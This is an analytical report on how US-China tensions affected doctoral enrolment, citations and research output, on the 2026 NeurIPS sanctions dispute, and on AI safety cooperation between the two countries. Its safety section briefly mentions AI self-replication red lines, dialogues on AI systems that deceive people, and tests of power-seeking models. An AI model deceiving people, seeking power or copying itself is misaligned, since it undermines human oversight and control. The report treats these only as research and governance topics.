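*Building a Wall Around Science*, which Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao revised in May 2025, covers citations, scientists' output and the training of Chinese students in America. They date the break in relations to 2016, when Donald Trump campaigned for president on hostility to China, rather than to the China Initiative of 2018. Their data stop in 2019, so the pandemic can't have affected the results, though it may have affected those of the studies of the NIH letters and of Chinese researchers with American coauthors.

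The team made six difference-in-differences comparisons, all covering science, engineering and medicine in general.

| Outcome | Affected group | Comparison group | Change after 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a doctorate in the US | Students with Chinese names | Other students | −15% |
| Taking a job in the US after a US degree | Graduates with Chinese names | Other graduates | −4% |
| Foreign work that Chinese papers cite | American papers | British papers | −6.5% |
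| Citing Chinese papers | American teams | British teams | No clear change |
| Output of scientists in the US | Those with Chinese names | Similar scientists with other names | −8% to −11% |
| Output of scientists in China | Those who mainly cited American work | Those who mainly cited British work | No clear change |

### Doctoral students

The career records come from ORCID, a website where researchers post CVs under a personal identifier code. The team collected the CVs that were public in 2022 and kept those of 129,223 people who had begun a doctorate between 2008 and 2019. It used a program to infer from each name whether the student was of Chinese descent. About 24% of the whole sample enrolled in the United States, so the 15% fall amounts to 3 to 4 percentage points.

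Sixteen per cent of the students had a Chinese name, but only 11% had taken their earlier degree in China, so about three in ten of those with Chinese names had studied elsewhere. Enrolment fell by 3.9 percentage points among students educated in China and by 2.3 points among those with Chinese names who had studied elsewhere. Flynn and colleagues take the drop in the latter group as a sign that students were reacting to hostility towards their ethnicity, because American policy was concerned with ties to China.

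The decline happened in Republican-leaning states, where enrolment of students with Chinese names fell by 3.5 points, but not in Democratic-leaning ones. Two universities also provided counts of doctoral applications by nationality. Chinese applications dropped by about a third relative to those from other countries at the university in a Republican-leaning state, and there was no drop at the other. Two universities are a very small sample, but students apply before any admissions or visa decision, so the drop must reflect their own choices.

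China's improving universities could produce the same geographic pattern. Many of the most selective American science departments are in California, Massachusetts and other Democratic-leaning states. Students with good offers at home would turn down middling American universities before Berkeley or MIT, so other states would lose students even if politics played no part. Two findings count against this explanation. Students with Chinese names did not become more likely to enrol in China after 2016, and the decline was steepest among graduates of top-ranked universities, who had the best chance of a place at Berkeley. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

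ORCID data are also incomplete because researchers join by choice. About 11% of researchers with Chinese names have an account, compared with 16% of others. A change in who joins could be mistaken for a change in where students go.

The sample also includes only people who gave an end date for every degree. American doctorates often take five or six years, so many students who started one in 2018 had no end date to give in 2022, while those who started a shorter British doctorate did. This removes recent students at American universities whatever their background, but it lowers the measured share going to America by more percentage points in whichever group goes there more often. Unfinished degrees would lower the numbers in every state, so they can't explain why only Republican-leaning states lost students.

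The team studied who stayed among 50,890 people who finished a degree in the United States and took a job within three years, about 85% of them in the country. Among those with doctorates, the share of graduates with Chinese names who stayed fell by about 3 percentage points relative to others. Jobs in other English-speaking countries account for only about a quarter of that fall, so the rest probably includes many people who went to China. The ORCID data seem reliable on this point, since their 83% stay rate for Chinese doctoral graduates of 2012 matches the official American figure.

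If both estimates are right, American employers gained about 18% fewer new PhD graduates with Chinese names than they otherwise would have (1 − 0.85 × 0.96), mostly because fewer students came to the United States.

### What a citation can show

A citation shows that researchers knew of a paper and thought it worth mentioning, and often that they used a result from it. It is poor evidence of contact or trust, since a chemist in Ohio may cite a Chinese measurement only after repeating it because they doubted it. Researchers also learn from papers they never cite, and they cite some papers only out of custom or to please a likely reviewer. When citations between two countries fall, researchers may be reading less of each other's work, or they may only be acknowledging less of it.

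### Chinese papers and American research

Flynn and colleagues studied about 2.1 million papers from 2011 to 2019 whose authors all worked in China. This excludes joint papers, so it separates the use of American research from collaboration with Americans. For each paper, the team calculated the shares of references to American and British papers. They chose Britain as a comparison because it has a similar mix of research fields to the United States, shares its language and attracts many Chinese students. On average, about 21% of a paper's references were to American papers and 4% to British ones.

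| References counted | Average American share | Fall relative to Britain | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 1.4 points | 6.5% |
| Published in the previous five years | 14% | 1.4 points | 10% |
| Among the 1% most cited in their field | 33% | 1.4 points | about 4% |
| Both recent and among the 1% most cited | 28% | 3.2 points | about 12% |

The team argues that the larger fall in references to recent work shows that less knowledge was reaching China, because a change in citing habits alone would have affected all references equally. But growth in Chinese research would produce the same pattern, because China's output rose so fast that Chinese alternatives were much easier to find among recent papers than among old ones.

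The comparison with Britain, meant to remove the effect of China's growth, does so only partly because the American share is about five times the British share. If Chinese authors replaced one in fifteen of their references to each foreign country's papers with a reference to a Chinese paper, the American share would fall by 1.4 points and the British share by less than 0.3. The difference of more than 1.1 points would then be attributed to political tension, even though Chinese authors had treated the two countries alike. Comparing proportional changes would avoid this.

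The team's best defence is that the gap between the two shares was steady before 2016 and then shrank abruptly. Chinese research was already growing quickly in those earlier years, so growth alone should have shrunk the gap sooner. Their other check, adding controls for field and year, is weaker. The estimate necessarily stayed at 1.38 points in every version, because each paper contributes one American and one British share, and anything common to the whole paper cancels out.

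Britain may also have gained from the tensions. If Chinese students chose British universities over American ones, they would have come to know British research better and cited it more, and the method would count that gain as a further American loss.

### Home bias

Home bias is the tendency of researchers to cite work from their own country more than its size would lead one to expect. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured it using 202 million citations to articles published in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021:

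home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − country's share of the world's papers

China published about 15% of the papers, so about 15% of the citations to Chinese work would come from China if nationality had no effect on citations. The actual share was 57%, a home bias of 42 percentage points. India and Iran had the next highest home bias, at 23 points each, and the United States had 16.

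A country's share of papers may be too low a benchmark when its output is growing as fast as China's. A paper from 2005 collects citations until 2021, by which time China was producing a much larger share of the literature. Using each country's share of all citations made as the benchmark largely corrects for this, and China's home bias remained nearly as large when measured that way.

Home bias makes raw citation counts a poor guide to how much other countries use Chinese research. China ranks second in total citations, but when Qiu and colleagues reduce each country's home citations to the expected number, it falls to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Some of the excess home citations may be favours to influential colleagues. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations are also less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic.

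China's home bias was already 28.5 points in 2000 and has risen steadily since, while other countries' home bias has changed little. This rise fits gradual changes inside Chinese science better than a sudden political break.

### American papers and Chinese research

Very few of American teams' references were to Chinese work even before the tensions. In the sample of 2.8 million American and British papers from 2011 to 2019, 1.7% of references were to Chinese papers. Flynn and colleagues found no significant change in the American share relative to the British one after 2016, and they conclude that tensions mainly reduced the flow of knowledge from America to China. The estimate is too imprecise to show this. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 7%, so American teams could have cut their use of Chinese papers by as much as Chinese teams cut their use of American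 ones.

The team did find that American papers with at least one author of Chinese descent cited less Chinese work. The share of their references going to Chinese work fell by 0.65 percentage points relative to similar British papers, about a quarter of the average. The researchers suspect that these authors were avoiding any sign of ties to China. But if more Chinese scientists moved to Britain instead of America after 2016, British teams would have cited more Chinese work, and the gap would have opened even if American teams had not changed what they cited.

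In chemistry, American papers are less likely to cite work from leading Chinese laboratories than comparable work from other countries. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, studied papers from the most productive 1% of laboratory heads, excluding those in America. They matched 6,905 papers from Chinese laboratories with 9,287 from other countries by journal, year, team size, seniority of the laboratory head and citations from outside the United States. For each paper, they used a PubMed similarity ranking to list later American papers on closely related topics. On average, 3.2% of the listed papers cited the earlier one. The rate for Chinese papers was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference of 28%.

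No other leading country in chemistry had a significant discount, and American patents also cited Chinese papers less. The discount showed no trend across papers published from 2000 to 2018, so it predates the recent tensions. The similarity lists include only 14% of the American papers that cited the sample, which limits the result to closely related work.

Prejudice against Chinese people is unlikely to explain the citation discount, because papers by 40 laboratory heads with Chinese names working outside mainland China had no discount. Qiu and colleagues think American chemists know less about work done in China. The discount was less than half as large for Chinese laboratory heads who had trained in America, and American authors with Chinese names cited Chinese papers about as often as papers from elsewhere. If American laboratories learn of Chinese findings mainly through these two groups,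 they would eventually use less Chinese research if fewer Chinese students came to America. A quality difference that the matching missed could also explain part of the discount.

### Output in the two countries

Flynn and colleagues matched 45,177 US-based scientists with Chinese names to 228,139 others with similar early records. After 2016, the number of papers published by scientists with Chinese names fell by about 8% relative to the others, and by about 11% in journals published in America. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing, which the team estimates as 1,858 additional departures, or about 4% of the group. The estimates were smaller in an earlier version from October 2024, at 2–6% for the fall in output and 7% for the rise in exits.

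These losses are much larger than the 1–2% fall in papers that Jia and colleagues found among life scientists with Chinese coauthors. The samples differ in career stage, which could explain this. Jia's scientists had already led several papers, while in 2012 those in the matched sample were on average only four or five years past their first. Many in the matched sample would have been students and postdocs, who often leave research for ordinary reasons.

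Mistakes in telling authors apart could also create false exits from publishing. The team classified scientists as US-based by their addresses from 2008 to 2012, so someone who moved to Shanghai in 2017 stays in the sample. If the database gives that person a new profile after the move, they appear to have stopped publishing. This error is especially likely with Chinese names, and it would become more common if more people moved.

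The decline was about as large among scientists with no recorded coauthor, grant, address or citation linking them to China. It was smaller, at 5.5%, among those with a Chinese surname and a Western first name. The team concludes that the hostility affected people because of their ancestry. If fear of investigators had caused the decline, it should have been larger among scientists with ties to China than among those without, and it wasn't.

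In China, Flynn's team compared 5,983 researchers who had mostly cited American work with 5,994 who had mostly cited British work. The first group's output fell by about 2% relative to the second's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Aghion and colleagues found a similar 2% fall in papers among Chinese researchers who had relied on American coauthors. Those researchers' citations fell by more, but Flynn's team did not use citations to measure output because recent papers had had too little time to be cited.

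### Whether relations broke in 2016

Flynn and colleagues argue that perceived hostility explains the results better than formal policy does, because the changes began in 2016 and the main American measures came in 2018. They cite the surveys of scientists' fears as support, but those date from 2021 and 2022 and can't show when the fear began. Before 2018, the American government had also begun bringing prosecutions of the kind later grouped under the China Initiative.

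The early timing is also a problem for their own explanation. Most papers published in 2016 were written in 2015 or earlier, and students who started a doctorate that autumn had applied around the end of 2015. Trump won the election in November 2016. Campaign speeches can hardly have changed reference lists that quickly, so something else probably started the fall in citations, even if politics later deepened it.

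The break in research ties after 2016 could have come from China. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Hostile U.S.-China Relations Are Hurting Science*, Glennon calls the tensions "very much mutual" and says both countries are trying to become self-sufficient in science. The study attributes the break mainly to the United States because China's policies were more gradual. But a Chinese author might cite fewer American papers because of American hostility or because they were encouraged to rely on Chinese science, and the comparison with Britain can't separate these two causes.

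The enrolment results are the best evidence for a political effect because they vary with the local political climate. Citations did fall, but the cause is much less clear.

### What carries over to AI

The study includes computing among its 11 fields but gives no separate results for it. Engineering, biomedicine and chemistry dominate the Chinese papers in the citation analysis.

Enrolment in AI probably fell too, but by a different amount. Leading AI departments such as those at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are in Democratic-leaning states, where the team found no fall. The students Flynn studied turned to other English-speaking countries, while more of the Chinese authors at NeurIPS now attend graduate school in China. The small decline in the share of students who stayed in the United States fits AI better, since most Chinese-origin AI researchers already at American institutions have stayed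 too.

The 2016 break in citations does not appear in AI, where citations between the United States and China had been falling further below the number expected by chance since 2000. Computer science is one of the 18 fields, out of 20, in which China had the largest home bias in citations of any country, but that result covers journals, not conferences.

Qiu and colleagues warn against applying the 28% discount to other fields. American AI researchers should find it easier than chemists to learn of Chinese work, because AI papers appear online for free and many come with open-weight models. Researchers could test whether the discount holds in AI by using the reviewers' scores that OpenReview publishes for accepted NeurIPS papers. They could match Chinese papers with others on the same topic and with the same scores, then compare how often Americans cite each group. The scores would measure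 quality independently of citations.

The results on output are the hardest to apply to AI, because in them a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing counts as having left science.

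## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute and other restrictions since 2025

Most studies of how politics affects research ties between the United States and China use data that end in 2021 or earlier, and few look at AI separately. The dispute over American sanctions that broke out at NeurIPS in March 2026 is a useful case because it directly concerned AI researchers and because the conference publishes the papers that would show an effect.

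### Four days in March

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California, so it must follow American sanctions law wherever the conference meets. On 23 March it published the handbook for the December 2026 conference, whose main venue is in Sydney. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

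The dispute arose from a link to a search tool on the US Treasury's website. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to enforce. The Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list blocks almost all dealings with the people and organisations on it, and NeurIPS already refused papers from them. Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the AI company Megvii are on a separate Treasury list, which only stops Americans from investing in them. Read literally, the new rule excluded these companies too. The Wire China understood it to cover their collaborators as well. On that reading, an American professor with a coauthor at Huawei could not have submitted their joint paper to NeurIPS.

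The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main Chinese society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March with a statement reproduced in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (詹, 2026). The federation asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals unless the organisers corrected the rule.

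On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national federation of scientific societies, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The Chinese Association of Automation also asked its members to stay away (The Star, 2026, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*). Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, joined the protest the same day by announcing that she would not review for NeurIPS.

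CAST stopped funding travel to the conference on 27 March. NeurIPS withdrew the rule later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. The restriction now applies only to organisations on the SDN list.

In an apology on its *2026 Conference* page, the NeurIPS foundation blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and wrote that it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. This is plausible, because linking to a general search tool instead of one list is an easy mistake, and the corrected rule matches the conference's earlier practice. But the foundation left the link up for four days and apologised only hours after CAST cut the funding, so Chinese pressure probably decided when it apologised. Computing conferences and publishers can't easily do without Chinese authors. The director of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher, told The Wire China that corresponding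 authors based in China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles it published last year.

### What the correction left in place

Tang describes the withdrawn rule as a ban on entities on the SDN list, which would mean that the correction changed nothing. Baptista's account is more convincing because it explains what NeurIPS corrected. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, so hundreds of Chinese organisations remain barred, although few of them are likely to write machine-learning papers. NeurIPS has not met the CCF's demand for equal submission rights for all institutions.

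The handbook also became less informative. In the copy online on 13 April, the section on institutional eligibility is a single line referring readers to US State Department guidelines, although the Treasury keeps the SDN list (NeurIPS, 2026). The later third version has the same line (NeurIPS, 2026). An author at a Chinese company on another US list has to work out alone whether the paper is eligible.

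Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born researcher at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked the Treasury for exemptions. The Treasury has reversed course before, in 2004, when it withdrew a ruling that would have made journals ask permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. Other critics wanted the foundation to leave American jurisdiction. Moving only the conference would not be enough, since the rule applied even to a meeting in Australia.

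### The Chinese measures after the apology

The Wire China reported in April that CAST kept its position after the apology and would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assessed scientists. CAST's *Statement* (2026) describes a narrower measure, under which applicants for CAST-funded projects can't list these papers among their representative achievements. CAST will still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society has evaluated it. CAST also funds much less research than the National Natural Science Foundation of China, so the rule itself should affect few careers.

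The CCF's threat was more serious in practice. Chinese universities use its list in promotions and performance reviews, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网). A researcher whose best paper appeared at a delisted conference could get less credit for it.

Many researchers seem to have responded more to the political signal than to the details. A Chinese scientist who had overseen reviews for NeurIPS as an area chair told The Wire China that many peers would not submit for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another scientist was undecided, partly because coauthors in different regions and companies had different constraints. Since a paper normally needs every author's consent, a small share of reluctant researchers can keep out a larger share of papers. If one researcher in ten refused to submit and each paper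 had three authors who decided independently, about 27% of papers would not be submitted to NeurIPS.

Researchers could submit those papers to another leading conference a few months later, and the joint ones would still count as joint papers. A fall in joint papers at NeurIPS alone would therefore show that the boycott worked, but not that American and Chinese researchers were working together less.

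The dispute may gradually shift Chinese research towards domestic conferences. In April, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of China's AI conferences to discuss how to make them more competitive, according to the former area chair. If Chinese researchers sent more of their best work there, fewer foreigners would see it, and databases that cover Chinese venues poorly would miss more of it.

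### What NeurIPS 2026 can show

NeurIPS 2026 opened in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Counts of joint papers usually appear after the conference; WIRED published its count for the 2025 conference the month after it ended. The awards and speaker list provide only individual examples.

None of the four best papers in the main track has an author at a Chinese institution, according to *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). But one runner-up is a joint paper by researchers at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California, so at least one team with members in both countries took part despite the boycott call.

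One of the best papers shows a tie that a count of joint papers would miss. Researchers at the American chip company NVIDIA used DeepSeek's R1, which anyone may use, as the teacher for one stage of training their reasoning model, Nemotron-Cascade. American agencies complain about distillation in the opposite direction, in which Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models.

The invited speakers include Liu Tieyan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Liu as the first person to give an invited talk at the main venue while employed by a university or research institute in mainland China. Liu had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research, so the talk is also a product of older ties. It shows that the organisers wanted a prominent Chinese speaker and that one was willing to come, which a complete boycott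 would have prevented.

Even a full count may not be enough to tell whether the dispute reduced joint work. In 2025, joint papers made up 2.7% of the main track. If the 2026 conference is about as large, their share would have to fall to roughly 2.1% before chance became an unlikely explanation. The boycott could therefore have removed one joint paper in ten without a drop large enough to distinguish from chance.

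The share of Chinese papers is easier to measure, because there are so many. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, can serve as a comparison because researchers submitted papers for its July 2026 meeting before the dispute began. 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research institute MTRI, which used eight language-model agents to sort all 6,341 accepted papers by topic.

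| ICML 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by location of first author | 2,446 (39%) | 1,675 (26%) |
| Share of the 536 spotlight papers | 29% | 32% |
| Papers with an author in the country that also have their first author there | 84% | 69% |

China passed the United States at ICML for the first time in 2026, although American first authors still had more spotlight papers. If the Chinese share fell at NeurIPS between 2025 and 2026 but rose at ICML, the boycott would be the most likely reason. Comparing the two conferences in 2026 alone would be weaker evidence, because they may attract different authors in any year. The same comparison for joint papers would need data from several conferences to reach large enough numbers.

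### Submissions and attendance at IJCAI

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Bremen in August 2026, shows that publication and the movement of researchers can follow very different patterns. The CCF had downgraded the conference from A, its top category, to B, which should have made a paper there less valuable to Chinese academics. They still submitted more than 4,000 papers.

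| IJCAI 2026 | China's share of the total |
|---|---|
| Submissions | Over 60% |
| Accepted papers | About 55% |
| Registrations | 26% |

The middle figure is an estimate. Leiphone reports 541 accepted papers from China. The conference's four largest topics had 443 papers, or 44.7% of all accepted papers, which implies a total of about 990.

China had 669 registrations, two more than Germany, the host country, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants at the conference than that. Bo An, a deputy chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the gap to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants. This obstacle came from a third country and would have kept these researchers from meeting Americans and Europeans alike.

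Leiphone concludes that people overestimate the influence of the CCF's ranking. The submission count is weak support for this, because the article gives no comparable figure for earlier years. Chinese AI research is also growing everywhere, so there might have been even more submissions without the downgrade. IJCAI is an imperfect guide to NeurIPS as well, because a lower ranking reduces the reward for a paper, while a boycott can make submitting look disloyal.

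Submission counts do not measure lost contact between researchers, because a paper can go through anonymous review and into the proceedings with little personal contact. People who attend the conference can talk for an hour at a poster, meet a future supervisor or agree on a project. If they stay at home, the loss will show up years later as fewer joint papers, and analysts will have trouble connecting it to a refused visa.

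CAST's decision to stop paying for travel to NeurIPS works in the same way. A Chinese laboratory could ignore the boycott, publish its paper and send nobody to Sydney, and the count of papers would not change. With three venues, researchers who can't get an American visa can go to Sydney or Paris, but they won't meet an American colleague who chose Atlanta. Conferences could measure this by publishing how many people from each country attended each venue. IJCAI's programme chair, Diego Calvanese, presented registrations as only a first step and did not analyse attendance.

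### American measures since 2025

American politicians have proposed much broader restrictions on research with China than the NeurIPS rule, and some of the strictest have failed. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked the Justice Department to bring back the China Initiative, but the department had not done so by the end of that year.

The House of Representatives added the SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence bill in September 2025. The proposal would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with institutions linked to China or other designated adversaries. Congress left it out of the defence law that Donald Trump signed in December 2025.

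A rule of this kind would apply to past work that was acceptable at the time, so even proposing it could make scientists cautious. It would also make collaboration harder to measure. If an American professor could lose a grant over a joint paper, some teams would stop working together, but others might continue and leave a coauthor's name off the paper. Both would appear in a database as lost collaboration.

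Visa policy has changed direction more than once. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. A narrower 2020 order barring graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that support China's military has remained in force through both changes of president.

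The risk that the rules will change again could deter students from choosing a five-year American doctorate, even if few lose their visas. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it was now very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. This describes one department, and better opportunities in China could also explain it, but it fits the tracker's evidence that more Chinese AI researchers now attend graduate school at home.

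The science agreement between the two governments, first signed in 1979 and extended for five years in December 2024, does little for AI. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the American government considers to include AI. It also governs cooperation between government agencies, so professors don't need it to write a paper together. Its renewal is therefore poor evidence about ties in AI, although letting it lapse would have sent a strong signal to scientists in other fields.

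Informal caution may matter as much as formal rules. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Ren had seen very few collaborations between the two countries, if any. WIRED found 141 joint papers at the conference that year, so Ren's account is better evidence of attitudes in one professor's circle than of the total number of collaborations.

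### Chinese limits on travel

Chinese limits on travel by AI staff are hard to document because officials can give instructions privately to companies or individuals. Press reports in early 2025 described officials advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), a brief news summary, mentions reports that Beijing had stopped the founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving China, which complicated Meta's plans to buy the company.

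The Manus case concerned the sale of a company, so it doesn't show that ordinary researchers face the same limits. If they did, staff at leading companies would stop meeting foreign colleagues, and counts based on published papers would show little of the change.

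## What these ties imply for cooperation on AI safety

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Many people who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI would start with safety, because an accident with one country's systems could hurt the other. Existing joint safety research would be a natural base for this cooperation, but there is very little data on how much of it exists.

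### Counts of safety papers

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) provides the main figures, using ETO's tracker to find the countries where American safety researchers have coauthors. China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest partner in 2017 and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign coauthor, so Chinese coauthors appear on only a minority of them.

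The ranking does not adjust for size, so China's rapid growth alone could have put it ahead of Britain. The data also stop in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they miss nearly all the safety research on current language models.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted Chinese papers, not joint ones, in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It found nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models in the six months before the report came out in May. Their subjects included making a language model forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether a model seeks power. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them.

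Fifteen papers a month is about 180 a year. If 16% of them had a foreign coauthor, as Chinese AI papers in general did in 2022, that would be about 29 papers. If about a quarter of those foreign partnerships were with Americans, as ASPI found for critical technologies, only seven or eight papers a year would be joint work between the two countries. The leading safety groups probably have more foreign contacts than the average laboratory, so the real number could be several times higher. Even then, a fall from 24 joint papers to 18 could easily be due to chance, so a yearly count would be a poor guide to whether ties were getting stronger or weaker.

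The number of safety papers also depends on how they are defined. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes chatbots more useful as well as less likely to produce harmful text. Including this work will make the count much larger, but many of the added papers will have authors who mainly wanted a better product.

### Joint work outside the paper counts

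Some cooperation on safety happens through meetings, statements and reports, which publication databases record poorly or not at all. Yaqi Li describes the main examples in a prize essay published by China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

The longest-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University. It began in October 2019 and has met 12 times, and private foundations pay for it. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

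The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously and being used to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

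The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It has 88 signatories from 11 countries. A publication database would count it as one joint paper at most.

Governments have taken part in some joint reports too. Britain led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim version of May 2024. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

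Li argues that this cooperation intensified after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and dropped the previous administration's AI safety policy. The essay shows that the cooperation continued, but it has no yearly counts of meetings, participants or documents that could show whether it intensified.

### Whether contacts lead to agreements

Supporters of joint research expect it to help governments later, because scientists who have worked together know whom to call in the other country and use terms in the same way. Officials who want an agreement then don't have to start from nothing. If this were the main influence on official cooperation, that cooperation should increase after periods of close research ties.

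Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue.

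Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. At first only the Chinese government announced it, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations. The expert dialogues continued while official talks were stopped, and the share of joint papers at NeurIPS barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Research ties therefore can't explain why the official talks stopped or why they resumed.

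The dialogues may still have influenced what officials discuss. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Researchers from both countries had discussed similar subjects for years, but advisers in either government could have suggested the same agenda without the dialogues.

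Li finds few routes from the dialogues into policy. There is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards, and the experts who attend the dialogues seldom work with the security specialists who brief Congress. In China the experts are closer to the state. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, includes research bodies with direct government ties. These ties make it easier for members to reach officials, but Western partners can't always tell whether a Chinese coauthor is giving an independent opinion or the government's.

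The White House calls its dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The difference is probably harmless as long as both sides know they mean the same technology, but it would matter more in a written agreement, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for future systems far more capable than people.

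Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes a more modest case for contact that doesn't depend on any agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems out of self-interest and tells the other something about how it does so. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none and feel more pressure to race. A Chinese official's assurance that China takes a risk seriously proves little by itself, but American experts can usually tell from a long conversation whether Chinese experts have thought hard about the problem.

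Cooperation on AI safety requires the right people on both sides. At the 2024 Geneva talks, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Researchers who already know the field in both countries could suggest better-matched delegations, and this may be the most practical use of existing research ties.

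### What the governments agreed in late 2026

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

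China is more willing than the United States to support international rules, and Xi has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The American government does not accept global regulation, but both governments accept direct talks with each other, which is roughly what Sheehan's proposal requires.

Sheehan also warns against letting the dialogue become a negotiation in which China offers safety measures in return for access to American chips. A country that adopts safety measures only as a concession is unlikely to carry them out well. The setting of the talks makes such bargaining more likely. The September round took place within trade negotiations, and disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

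### Safety work that could help a rival

Many people in Washington object to joint safety research because it could make Chinese AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities. It could help the rival more than the country that shares. It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers examine to estimate the damage from AI cyberattacks. It could also let a partner sabotage or misuse what the two sides build together.

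They then rate these risks for four kinds of safety work. Verification means technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared software and computers for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

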